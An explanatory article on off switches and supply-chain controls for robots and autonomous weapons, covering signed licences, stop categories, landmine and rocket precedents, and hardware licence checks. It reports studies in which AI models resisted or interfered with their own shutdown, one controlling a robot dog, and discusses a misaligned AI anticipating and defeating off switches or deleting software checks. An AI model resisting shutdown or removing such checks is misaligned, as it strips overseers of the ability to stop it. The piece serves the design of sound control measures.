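# Remote-disable mechanisms and supply-chain controls for robots and autonomous weapons

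## What the proposals are and what they are meant to stop

A remote-disable mechanism, or off switch, is any means of disabling a machine from a distance. Supply-chain controls act earlier, through government limits on who may make, sell, import or export the parts that such machines need. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed both for robots and for autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action). The two belong together because limits on parts don't affect machines that already exist, and off switches only work on machines that have them.

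There are three types of proposal. One is the stop command, a signal that turns a machine off. The machine runs unless it receives the signal, so anyone who blocks the signal keeps it running.

A machine with an expiring licence works only while someone keeps renewing its permission to run. The holder (the person or body in charge of the switch) disables it by letting the licence expire rather than sending a command. Blocking the signal therefore stops the machine once the current licence runs out. This is useful if the machine has been stolen, but it can also stop a machine whose owner has driven it into a tunnel.

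Parts control is a legal limit on a component such as a battery, a chip or an actuator (the motor, gearing and electronics that move one joint of a robot). It works without sending a signal to the machine or relying on the machine to respond. It works slowly, by capping how many machines anyone can build, and it cannot target an individual robot.

An off switch can fail to stop a machine that should stop (a failed stop) or stop one that should keep working (a wrongful stop). When communications break down, stop commands tend to produce failed stops, while licences tend to produce wrongful ones.

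### Five dangers

People who propose off switches have quite different emergencies in mind, and a design that handles one can be useless or harmful in another.

The mildest case is a single malfunctioning robot. A humanoid falls on a factory worker or, in an example from Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, a robot hands a knife to a toddler. (The three are founding Convergent Robotics, a laboratory that will look for safety failures in robots.) No one is trying to prevent the shutdown in these cases, so a button on the robot's back would often be enough. Remote disabling is useful only when no one is close enough to press it.

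A disable switch is harder to design for captured weapons, because it has to withstand an enemy who has the machine, a workshop and plenty of time to take it apart.

Another danger is that outsiders take control of a fleet, either because hackers have broken in or because a foreign maker uses access that it kept after the sale. For humanoids the foreign maker is nearly always Chinese. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. A company that can update its robots over a network can in principle also halt or redirect them. A company that only supplies a service the machines depend on can disrupt them too. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported in November that new restrictions on Starshield, the American company SpaceX's satellite service for governments, were disrupting Ukrainian crews and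 interceptors that hunt Russian drones. Nobody had sent those aircraft a stop command. An exporter that keeps a remote switch to deal with captured weapons, the previous danger, also creates this one, because it keeps control over its foreign customers' fleets.

A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals at odds with those of the people who built it or use it. If such a system directed a large fleet of robots, it could foresee the off switch and work against it in advance, which a faulty robot cannot. How soon this could happen depends on how well an AI could manage without people. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems with factories, mines and robots could keep themselves going if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance below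 10 per cent within twenty, mainly because robots wear out and factories take years to build. Both think an AI that relied on robots would need millions of them. A robot off switch would not stop an AI that relied instead on tiny semi-biological machines, a route Cotra takes seriously, or on directing people who wear cameras and earpieces, which Lee grants is possible in theory.

Last, a fleet's own commanders may use it to seize power. Coups have so far needed soldiers willing to take part, and Alt and colleagues argue that military automation could cut the number of people who must agree from thousands to a few. The commanders are also the most obvious people to hold the disable switch, but if they alone hold it, it gives no protection against them.

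### How a machine knows that an order is genuine

Stop commands and licences both use digital signatures. A digital signature is a number attached to a message that only one party can produce and anyone can check. Without a signature check, anyone who could send a robot a radio message could stop it.

The signer has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key is used to make signatures and must stay secret. For an off switch, it is the holder's signing key. The public key is used to check signatures, and the maker can store it in every robot because someone who extracts it from a chip could check orders but not issue them.

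A toy version of one common method, RSA, shows the arithmetic. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. Suppose that robot 12 needs its licence renewed, and the holder writes: "Robot 12 may work until noon on Friday." A standard formula boils this text down to a short number, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. Say the fingerprint is 5. The holder raises it to the power of the private key, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

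$$5^7 = 78{,}125, \quad \text{which leaves } 14.$$

The holder sends the message with the signature 14. The robot raises the signature to the power 3 and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33:

$$14^3 = 2{,}744, \quad \text{which leaves } 5.$$

It then computes the message's fingerprint, also gets 5, and accepts the licence. If a thief changes "Friday" to "December", the fingerprint becomes, say, 8. The signature still yields 5, so the robot rejects the message, and the thief cannot make a signature for 8 without the private key. With numbers this small, anyone can split 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, 7. Real keys use numbers of six hundred digits or more, and nobody has published a practical way to split those on an ordinary computer.

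A signature does not stop an attacker from recording a genuine message and replaying it later. A nonce, which is a number used only once, lets the robot detect the replay. Before each renewal, robot 12 picks a new random number, such as 7305, and sends it with its request. The holder must include 7305 in the text before signing. Last week's licence contains last week's number, so the robot rejects it. A stop command broadcast to ten thousand machines cannot use a separate nonce from each, so a designer would more likely use a counter there. Every order carries a higher number than the one before, and a machine ignores any order that does not.

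This establishes only that someone with the private key signed this order recently. The signature doesn't show whether that person stole the key or signed under threat. It also doesn't help if a mechanic bypasses the computer that checks the order by wiring the motors directly to the battery.

### Where the idea came from

The best-known case for off switches in weapons is *The Case for Kill Switches in Military Weaponry*, a 2014 Scientific American essay by the internet-law scholar Jonathan Zittrain. He was responding to events that summer, when the insurgent group ISIS captured the Iraqi city of Mosul and took the Humvees, helicopters, anti-aircraft cannons and M1 Abrams tanks that the United States had supplied to three Iraqi army divisions. ISIS paraded the equipment, then used it to take the Mosul Dam from Kurdish defenders, and the United States began bombing weapons it had supplied.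 Zittrain asked why a tank's owner shouldn't be able to disable it after a theft, as a phone's owner can.

The main design in Zittrain's essay is an expiring licence. Any weapon with electronics would stop working on a set date unless it received a coded "renew" signal from one of several satellites. The satellites would send renewals routinely unless the weapon had been stolen. Zittrain cited a precedent in permissive action links, the locks that keep American nuclear weapons inert until someone enters the right codes.

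Zittrain considered three possible holders of the switch. The first was the army that received the weapons, in which case the Iraqi government could have disabled the tanks in the parade. The second was the supplying government, which would turn weapons into a service and drive some buyers elsewhere. The third was the UN Security Council, where a veto would usually block the switch's use. Zittrain worried that the switch might fail when needed, and worried more that an enemy might trigger it. Tanks start without an ignition key because soldiers lose keys in battle. He also saw that exporters who trusted the switch might supply more weapons, and that if whoever captured them then learned to bypass it, the world would be worse off than before.

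The security technologist Bruce Schneier linked to the essay in Schneier (2014), *Kill Switches for Weapons*, and the readers who commented there were mostly scornful. They are largely anonymous, so their arguments can be judged only on their merits, but some are sound. One wrote that anybody with long physical access to a weapon will find a way past the switch, so it would work only once, by surprise. Another objected that the timer would stop running because munitions sit in bunkers for twenty years with the power off.

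A nonce partly answers the complaint about the clock. A weapon that has lost track of the date can require a fresh signed permission when it starts up, but it then needs a working link at the moment of use, when an enemy will be jamming. The complaint about tampering is stronger, though how strong depends on the machine. A third reader thought a switch might work in something like the F-35 fighter, which cannot operate without huge amounts of software, so a captor would gain little by bypassing the switch. By that test, a robot whose every movement depends on a computer is a much better candidate than a Humvee, and the idea may suit the machines of 2026 better than those Zittrain was writing about.

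*Safeguarding Humanity*, a post by K G Lakmal Deshapriya on the AI-risk forum LessWrong, extends the idea to robots in general. Deshapriya proposes that the main processor of every robot, including military ones, draw its power through a one-time-programmable chip, which nobody can rewrite after its program is set. Only the manufacturer or owner could use the chip to cut the power. Deshapriya acknowledges that the plan fails if an AI builds separate robots without the chip. This is a large gap, because the AI that most needs stopping is the one most likely to build them. Of the three families, only parts control applies to such robots, because a robot built in secret still needs motors and batteries.

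One reader's reply to Deshapriya asked how the chip would receive the order, since a metal body shields an antenna and robots could wrap the antenna in foil. Foil would not help if the chip shut the robot down whenever a "live" signal stopped, but the robots might then broadcast a fake one. The reader wrote that signing the signal with a private key would make it harder to forge but not impossible, since an attacker can target the people who hold the key.

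Licences have since been proposed for AI chips too. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for chips that run only with a valid "operating license". The think tank said countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in every cutting-edge chip.

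### How many machines there are

Any scheme has to reach enough machines to make a difference. Coverage is the share of relevant machines with a working off switch, and raising it looks very different for humanoids than for drones.

Makers shipped more than 16,000 humanoid robots in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 in the first nine months, according to figures from the market analysts Counterpoint in Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Most of the quarter's growth came from robots that serve people in parks, shops and other public places. In August, Counterpoint Research (2026) had forecast over 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure. These counts are uncertain. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint counted about 22,000 and its rival IDC nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*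 (2026). A Chinese industry report claimed over 40,000 from China alone, according to Tao and Zhang's *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026).

Four-legged robots are more numerous. JRJ's *上半年全球四足机器人出货量加速增长，行业应用成核心引擎，全年出货量预计首破9万台* (2026) reports that nearly 35,000 were shipped in the first half of 2026 by Counterpoint's count and over 49,000 by IDC's. Counterpoint found that about 40 per cent went to industrial uses; security patrols and plant inspection are among the uses that are growing. It expects shipments to exceed 90,000 for the full year.

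Two Chinese companies, AGIBOT and Unitree, shipped about three quarters of the humanoids in Counterpoint's half-year count, and the top five companies shipped 86 per cent. A rule that bound those five would cover most new humanoids, but it would miss those already sold unless the makers could add a remote-disable switch by software update. Unitree alone sold nearly 39,000 legged robots from 2023 to 2025, according to prospectus figures in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

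Military drones are made in far larger numbers than humanoid robots. Ukraine made 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025, and planned 7 million for 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026). At that rate, Ukraine would make more drones in three days than the number of humanoids forecast to ship worldwide that year. Actual output may have been higher. In late November, RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026) reported an estimate of 8 to 9 million for FPV drones alone, the small craft that pilots steer through an onboard camera. TechRadar, citing independent analysts, gives only 5 to 6 million for all types.

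Russia's output is even less certain. Ukraine's General Staff says that Russia planned more than 7 million FPV drones for 2026, as RBC-Ukraine (2026) reported, yet TechRadar cites Ukrainian intelligence for 1.2 to 1.8 million drones a year. The first figure is a plan rather than output, but that hardly explains a gap of four times or more. A piloted FPV drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, but the two can share the same airframe, motors and battery, so a limit on parts would affect both.

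Ukraine's drone budget also leaves little money for an elaborate lock. Kryzhanivska reports that the country set aside about 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026, an average of about 3,300 euros each.

### Why robots are harder to switch off than software

Axios points out that AI software has no red button, because powerful systems run across many computers at once. But the companies that run the data centres housing those computers can cut them off. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff who receive an alarm about a dangerous AI agent must pause its activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

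Alt and colleagues argue that robots take away much of this advantage because they are scattered and can move. Shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet may mean sending people to warehouses, hospitals and private homes, which is slow. A permanent network connection to every robot would be faster, but it would give hackers a way in and put a line to the outside world in people's homes. Some of the AI also has to run in fast control loops, because a robot that is losing its balance cannot wait for a distant server. If those loops run on the robot itself, cutting off the server may not stop it. The essay reports no experiments, and its authors are founding an organisation to work on the problem.

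A robot with capable hands might also remove a safety device from itself or from another robot, which software alone cannot do. Alt and colleagues think this makes any protection mounted on the robot much harder to secure. They add that switching the machines off becomes harder over time, because once warehouses and ports have been rebuilt around them and people have forgotten how to do the work, a society can hardly do without them.

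Robots are easier to stop while they depend on people for charging and repair. Lee describes the typical prototype as lasting an hour or two on a battery and needing repair after a few days. A fleet that depends on people for this work will halt within days if they stop doing it, but that protection shrinks as robots take over charging and repair.

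## Deciding what "off" means and how the order reaches the machine

The designer of an off switch has to decide early what state the machine should end up in, since cutting the power makes some machines more dangerous, and whether to stop it with a command or by letting its licence run out.

### How factory machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately, and friction and gravity bring the machine to rest. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

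An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, which both end with the power off, because a motor that still has power can start moving again if its controller fails. *Stop Category*, a guide from the sensor maker wenglor, reserves category 2, which leaves the power on, for changes of operating mode. JVL's *Emergency stop considerations* explains that the choice between 0 and 1 depends on a risk assessment of the machine. A heavy flywheel might spin for minutes after a category 0 stop, while its own motor could brake it in seconds. *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for the IRC5 robot controller, explains that a category 0 stop cuts the power to an industrial arm immediately, while in a category 1 stop the motors brake the arm and the power goes off after about one second.

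Resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine, according to Kollmorgen's *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*. The same rule makes sense for a remote switch. If a robot's licence is restored while a technician has an arm inside the casing, the robot should stay still until someone at the machine starts it.

These rules suit a person who can see the machine when pressing its stop button. Someone who can stop machines remotely may stop ten thousand at once without knowing which are on a staircase or lifting a patient out of bed. The stopped state therefore has to be tolerable in almost any position.

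### Why a walking robot falls

Both kinds of emergency stop end with the power off, which is fine for an arm bolted to the floor. But a humanoid with every joint braked and unpowered is not necessarily safe, according to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), the report of a study group at the engineering association IEEE.

A robot can stay upright without active balancing only while its centre of mass is above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. This area is wide for a robot on four wheels and small for one on two feet. When a two-legged robot is in mid-step, the area shrinks to a single foot, and the centre of mass is often outside it. The robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance and its next step stops it from falling.

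The average humanoid in the study is 163 centimetres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. Suppose its joints lock while it is leaning five degrees off balance. It then topples much like a rigid pole and hits the floor after a little more than a second. For a uniform pole of length $L$, the top lands at a speed of

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} = \sqrt{3 \times 9.8 \times 1.63} \approx 6.9 \text{ metres per second},$$

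or about 25 kilometres an hour. If the joints go limp instead, the robot crumples. That is probably better for someone standing a metre away and worse for a child or a pet at its feet.

The study group sketched five levels of behaviour for an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The levels are examples for a future standards committee, not rules. The right-hand column adds what each level depends on.

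| Level | What the robot does | What must still work after the order |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loses all power at once | Nothing |
| 1 | Brakes its joints | The brakes |
| 2 | Curls up to take less space, whatever is around it | Motors, power and basic software |
| 3 | Looks around, then moves to a safe position | All of that, plus cameras and planning software |
| 4 | Always moves in such a way that a collapse would hurt nobody | Nothing, but the software must have worked beforehand |

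A variant of level 3 keeps enough power in the joints to finish the movement after the main supply has failed. This matters for a remote switch that disconnects the battery, because the switch would cut off the energy the robot needs to sit down.

The higher levels rely on the robot's software. This hardly matters for ordinary faults, but if hackers or a misaligned AI control the software, the stop may never happen. A designer could get round this with a category 1 stop and a deadline. The robot gets, say, five seconds to sit down, and then a separate timer cuts the power whether it has sat down or not. A robot whose software still works properly will be on the floor by then. If the robot is under hostile control, it will fall over, but that is usually less harmful than leaving it running.

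There is no standard test yet for whether a humanoid stops safely. Safety engineers normally rate a protective function by its dangerous failures per hour. For the most critical functions of industrial robots, the usual requirement amounts to less than one failure per million hours. But a humanoid with no broken parts may sit down safely on a flat floor and fall on wet stairs. Prather and Keller's report therefore recommends measuring how often the whole manoeuvre succeeds, much as the car industry does for automated driving. It also notes that many standards forbid a stop from creating new hazards, while a humanoid may have to take a step or swing an arm to stop.

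The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that, according to its summary, need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. This abandons the old assumption that a machine without power is at rest, although the summary gives no rule for how the robot should stop. Novanta, which is taking part in the drafting, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. By 2026 the text had reached the committee draft stage, and DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* lists a parallel European version begun that January. The Information reported that roboticists disagree about how strict the standard should be.

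Even when finished, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It leaves out homes, military robots, robots that a person steers by remote control, and the humanoids in parks and shops, which account for most of the recent growth in shipments. For home robots, ISO points to an older standard, ISO 13482, which requires enough stability to avoid overturning. According to Prather and Keller's report, it refers designers to stability tests for wheelchairs.

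### Where a drone or a munition comes down

A quadcopter that loses power 100 metres up hits the ground after about four and a half seconds, at up to 160 kilometres an hour. Drone makers have therefore had to decide what the aircraft does when it loses its radio link. PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, lets the owner choose whether the drone hovers and waits, lands where it is, flies back to its starting point or, as a last resort, stops its motors.

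A drone that hovers drains its battery, and one that lands on the spot may come down on a motorway or in a lake. Returning home normally requires satellite navigation, and an enemy who jams the radio link will often jam that too. A military drone that flies home can also lead the enemy to its crew.

Armed forces can also let the machine carry on when it loses contact. They want autonomous weapons partly because such weapons keep working when jamming cuts the link. Requiring these weapons to stop whenever they lose contact would make them safer but would remove much of the reason for buying them.

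Some munitions, such as the Switchblade, a small American drone that circles and then dives into its target, let the operator call off an attack even during the dive. The operator has very little time to do this. At 40 metres a second, the drone travels 80 metres during a two-second delay in the video and radio. After an abort, it is still in the air with a live warhead and a draining battery, and it has to hit another target, explode somewhere empty, or disarm itself and crash. If it crashes, someone on the ground has to deal with an object that may still be dangerous.

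If the enemy captures a machine, "off" may have to include erasing its software and data. In September 2026 Iran captured a Dive-LD, an underwater drone that the American company Anduril makes for the US Navy. Trevithick (2026) reports in *Everything We Know About The U.S. Navy's Submersible Drone Iran Just Captured* that its designers had expected such losses and built it for waters where it might not come back. Ordinary radio hardly penetrates seawater, so a stop command would not reach such a vehicle until it surfaced, but an onboard timer would work at any depth.

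### The landmine rule

The law of war already provides for timers of this kind. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 requires drifting sea mines to become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. It does not limit how many may fail, but *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) does. This protocol is part of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and came into force in December 1998, according to UNODA's *CCW Amended Protocol II*.

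The protocol's limits apply to anti-personnel mines that aircraft, artillery or missiles scatter from a distance, and to those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas. Each mine needs two mechanisms. The first destroys the mine, normally by blowing it up, and no more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. The second is a backup that disables the mine by irreversibly exhausting an essential component, such as a battery. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function after 120 days.

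Of 10,000 mines, at most 1,000 may remain after 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120. If the self-destruct mechanism leaves the full 1,000, the backup has to disable at least 990 of them, so it must be at least 99 per cent reliable. A battery works well as the backup because it runs down even if everything else in the mine has broken.

States that could not comply immediately could defer these rules for older mines for up to nine years after the protocol took effect. For other scattered mines, mainly those meant for vehicles, the protocol sets no percentages and requires the two mechanisms only "to the extent feasible".

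Most of what the public knows about self-destructing mines in combat comes from *Military Operations* (2002), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. American forces scattered about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War, with timers set to 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Pentagon put their self-destruct reliability at 99.99 per cent, which would have left about 12 unexploded mines, but CMS, a contractor that cleared one of the seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield, reported finding 1,977 there.

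The contractor's count of 1,977 mines, from one sector alone, is 1.7 per cent of all the mines used. The protocol did not exist in 1991, but its limits give a sense of scale. The 30-day limit is 10 per cent, or 11,800 of the 118,000 mines used, so the contractor's count would be well within it. The 120-day limit would allow 118 working mines. Nobody established how many of the 1,977 still worked, so we don't know whether the Kuwaiti mines would have exceeded that limit. CMS staff told GAO that they had seen what they took to be American Gator mines explode, with no apparent trigger, more than a year after the war.

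The Pentagon disputed the count and suggested that the contractor had confused different types of ordnance. This has some support, since CMS reported 746 anti-tank mines of one artillery-fired type, while the military had recorded firing only 432 of them in the whole war. But the Pentagon offered no alternative figures. Its manager for mines had visited the clearance work and found the records thorough, and the Pentagon later used the same data in its own study. The Quaker lobbying group FCNL (2021) cites GAO for a failure rate 150 times the official one. The ratio is about right, but GAO presented it as an unexplained inconsistency, not a measured rate.

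Other military documents also contradict the 99.99 per cent. The Army's field manual said that 2 to 5 per cent of scattered mines fail to self-destruct. In one test of the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed, but only one was a hazardous dud. Many of the others had never armed and a few exploded early, so a failure rate means little unless it specifies what counts as a failure.

The military's best evidence was a series of proving-ground tests on almost 67,000 mines, which left no live mine behind. When nothing fails in $n$ trials, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about $3/n$. Here that gives

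$$\frac{3}{67{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{22{,}000}.$$

This is an impressive result for mines on a proving ground. But in 2020 the Department of Defense's *Landmine Policy* put the chance of an American mine still being active after its set period at only 6 in a million. Supporting that figure by direct testing would take about 500,000 mines with no failures. Engineers can reach such numbers by multiplying the failure rates of the two mechanisms, as long as nothing makes both fail together. Field conditions are also harsher. The manuals GAO reviewed warn that sand, snow, vegetation and slopes make the mines less reliable, and in Kuwait the wind buried some of them.

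In 2008 the United States decided that from 2019 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 per cent unexploded. In 2017 it postponed the rule indefinitely, as The Aviationist's *U.S. F-16 Shown with Mine-Dispensing Cluster Bombs* (2026) recounts.

Self-destructing mines are in current use. The United States announced two transfers of anti-personnel versions to Ukraine in late 2024, according to Mine Action Review's *Clearing the Mines 2025* (2025). A Pentagon memo of December 2025 allows American commanders to use such mines anywhere in the world, FCNL reports. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, weapons experts identified mines in pictures from near Shiraz as Gator anti-tank mines. US Central Command declined to comment on them to CBS News. Iranian media reported several deaths, according to TWZ's *Is The U.S. Dropping Anti-Tank Mines To Stop Iranian Missile Launchers*.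 Anti-tank mines fall under the feasibility clause, not the percentages.

A mine normally switches off by exploding, which endangers anyone nearby. According to the Army manual, mines do so at between 80 and 100 per cent of the set time, so a four-hour mine may explode after only 3 hours 12 minutes. Letting the battery run down is quieter, but nobody can tell by looking whether a mine's battery is dead, and deminers have to treat every mine as live, as Human Rights Watch (2004) pointed out. A robot lying on a floor poses a similar problem for whoever has to pick it up, so a disabled machine needs a visible sign that it cannot move.

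### Rockets and the stop command

A mine's timer can't receive commands, so nobody can stop the mine early or keep it working longer. A stop command is more flexible, but it works only if the machine receives it. Rocket ranges have spent decades making sure their commands get through. When a rocket leaves its safe corridor, a safety officer can send a radio command that shuts down the engines or blows the rocket apart before it reaches a town.

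The equipment on board, a flight termination system, is separate from the rocket's guidance. It has receivers used only for this command and batteries that power nothing else. Essential parts are duplicated so that either chain of receiver, battery and detonator can terminate the flight alone. The signal is coded to keep stray transmissions from setting off the charges. Older systems use combinations of audio tones, and newer ones use encrypted digital messages. American ranges also call for the signal to reach the rocket at least 12 decibels above the level the receiver needs, or about sixteen times the power.

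For the most dangerous flights, American launch rules require a design reliability of 99.9 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Using two independent chains of components makes this easier to reach, because if each works 97 per cent of the time, both will fail in only 0.09 per cent of cases. Proving the figure by trial would take about 3,000 successes in a row. Destroying that many rockets is impractical, so engineers test the components hard and calculate the system's reliability.

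Rocket safety systems have produced both justified and wrongful stops, and both outcomes matter for robots. When the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, its two boosters flew on out of control, and the safety officer destroyed them by command about 37 seconds later. In 2017 officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron even though the rocket was flying correctly. A contractor had set up ground equipment wrongly, so it stopped receiving the rocket's data, and a cautious rule called for ending the flight when that happened.

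On Starship's first full test flight, in April 2023, the termination order worked and the charges fired, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The system used no ground signal. An onboard computer compared the rocket's position with stored limits, so there was no link to jam. A robot could similarly halt whenever it leaves its permitted area, provided it can determine its position reliably.

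Much of this success depends on conditions that robots don't offer. A rocket flies for minutes over a cleared area, within reach of transmitters placed for the purpose, and no enemy has had the chance to take it apart. A humanoid may work for ten years, partly in basements and lifts where signals may not reach it. The ranges' methods are still worth copying, especially the separate receiver, but a robot's designers can't assume that a signal will always arrive. Ranges already allow for this with some unpiloted aircraft, whose systems end the flight when the signal has been missing for a set time, so the signal is in effect a licence that soon expires unless it is renewed.

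### How long a licence should last

If each licence lasts for a time $L$ and the machine replaces it halfway through with a new one of the same length, a machine in normal contact always has between $L/2$ and $L$ left.

In the worst case, the link goes down just before a renewal, when only $L/2$ is left, so the machine will always keep running through an outage shorter than $L/2$. If the link is fine but the holder refuses to renew, the machine runs for between $L/2$ and $L$ after the decision, from $L/2$ if the next renewal was just due to the full $L$ if the last one had only just happened.

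| Licence length | Renewal every | Survives any outage shorter than | Runs on after the holder stops renewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 to 60 minutes |
| 48 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 to 48 hours |
| 14 days | 7 days | 7 days | 7 to 14 days |

Renewing more often helps up to a point. A 16-hour licence that the machine renews every hour always has at least 15 hours left, so the machine can survive a 15-hour outage and will run for 15 to 16 hours after its holder refuses renewal. Renewal at half-life would need a 30-hour licence to survive the same outage. But no schedule can make the machine stop sooner after a refusal than the longest outage it can survive, because it cannot distinguish a refusal to answer from a broken link. This is true whether ordinary software or a chip checks the licence.

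The cost of short licences shows up in large fleets. Take 10,000 robots whose connections each fail four times a year, for an average of $\tau = 3$ hours. These figures are invented but not outlandish. If the lengths of the outages follow the usual exponential pattern, in which short ones are common and long ones rare, the chance that an outage outlasts the licence is

$$P = \frac{2\tau}{L}\left(e^{-L/2\tau} - e^{-L/\tau}\right).$$

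With one-hour licences this comes to 78 per cent, or about 31,000 wrongful stops a year across the fleet, compared with about two a year with 48-hour licences. Real outages are worse, because storms and wars cause more long ones than the formula assumes and affect thousands of robots at once.

None of these licences expires soon enough to stop a robot that is hurting someone. That requires a stop command or a button. Most machines should also have a licence, in case somebody blocks the command. The licence's length depends on how long the machine could do harm while the command cannot get through, and on who suffers if it stops for no reason.

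**A warehouse robot** can use a short licence because it works on its owner's network, with staff nearby, and a wrongful stop is more likely to lose money than lives. One hour is reasonable if the server that issues renewals is in the building. If the server is in a distant data centre, one fault can stop the robots in every warehouse that relies on it. In October 2025 a failure at Amazon's cloud division disrupted thousands of companies' services for about 15 hours. One-hour licences issued from there would have expired early in the outage, while the 16-hour licence with hourly renewal would just about have lasted.

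**A home robot** has a worse internet connection and no technician. If it only cleans, a 48-hour licence is enough, since a day without internet is unusual and a missed cleaning does no harm. If a disabled person relies on it to get out of bed, 14 days is the better choice, even though a thief with a charger could use the robot for up to two weeks. No licence length helps if the company that renews the licences goes out of business, so a scheme for home robots needs someone to take over the renewals. In December 2024 the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working when its servers shut down.

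**A drone under jamming** is the hardest of the three cases, but a designer can avoid much of the difficulty by checking the licence only before take-off. A small attack drone flies for perhaps 25 minutes. With one-hour licences renewed at half-life, it takes off with at least 30 minutes left and needs no renewal in the air. But a crew that lost its link for an hour, through jamming or because the owner of a satellite network restricted the service, would be unable to use any of its stored drones. A 48-hour licence gives the crew at least a day to restore the link, and the licence on a drone captured intact still expires within two days. That seems the best of the three lengths for ordinary front-line use.

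If a licence runs out in flight, the motors should keep turning but the warhead should not arm. This scheme works less well for weapons that wait for their targets. A drone that lies in ambush beside a road for two weeks, out of contact, needs a licence that lasts at least that long, and its holder cannot recall it during that time.

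## Building the check into hardware

A licence can disable a robot only if some part of the robot checks the licence and stops working once it expires. The obvious place for this check is the main computer's software, where it costs almost nothing to add, but anyone who can change that software can delete the check.

### Why the check belongs below the software

Manufacturers often update their robots' software, and an AI model that can write code may be able to edit files on the computer that runs it. If the licence check is one of those files, the AI or a hacker can remove it.

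In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, an AI model controlling a robot dog prevented its own shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. In a related software test, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* found that three models from 2025 always complied once their instructions clearly gave shutdown priority. However, Schlatter et al. (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. A check that the model cannot reach works whether the model is resisting shutdown or has misread its instructions.

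If the check is moved to a separate security module, the module has to start by itself, for example on a timer, rather than wait for a request. *GAROTA* (2021), a security design for microcontrollers (the small, cheap computers inside appliances and sensors), points out that malware in control of a device can discard any request meant for the module.

Most microcontrollers already have a suitable timer, called a watchdog, which restarts the chip when it reaches zero. Working software keeps resetting the countdown, so the chip restarts only if the software crashes. In *The Lazarus Effect*, Huber, Hristozov and colleagues (2020) turned the watchdog into an expiring licence. A protected area of the chip issues a nonce and resets the countdown only when the server that manages the device returns that nonce in a signed ticket. The chip's ordinary software carries these messages, so malware there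 can discard tickets but cannot forge them.

The watchdogs on these chips can count for a few minutes at most, so the protected area also keeps a counter. For a ten-minute licence on a one-minute watchdog, the protected area resets the timer ten times without a ticket and then lets it run out. A larger counter allows a licence of hours or weeks. When the licence expires, the chip restarts into a small trusted program that runs only software the server has approved. In a robot, that program could also keep the motors still.

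Huber and colleagues also had to prevent malware from freezing the watchdog timer by putting the chip into deep sleep, which can stop the timer's clock. The protected area therefore blocks those sleep modes. Their prototype runs on a type of chip that costs between a few cents and a few dollars, and it needs no extra hardware. They assume, though, that the attacker is remote and can block the connection only for a limited time, so the prototype does not protect against someone who can physically tamper with the hardware.

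### Petrie's security blocks

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a check for AI accelerators, the large chips that train and run AI models in data centres. The check should also withstand physical attack. Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret project with about a billion dollars that is trying to unlock thousands of chips. The design uses licences because nobody can reliably send a stop command to a chip in an unknown, shielded room with no internet connection.

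Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Every block controls some simple operation that the chip cannot do without, and works independently of the others:

1. When the chip powers up, the block's usage allowance, a count of the operations it may still permit, is zero. Its part of the chip does nothing.
2. The block produces a nonce of 128 random bits. They come from a loop of logic gates whose timing varies unpredictably, which takes as few as 70 transistors.
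3. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks, and the owner passes them to the holder of the switch.
4. If the holder approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with its private key.
5. The block checks the signature with a public key that the factory has built into the circuit, and checks that the licence is for its own nonce.
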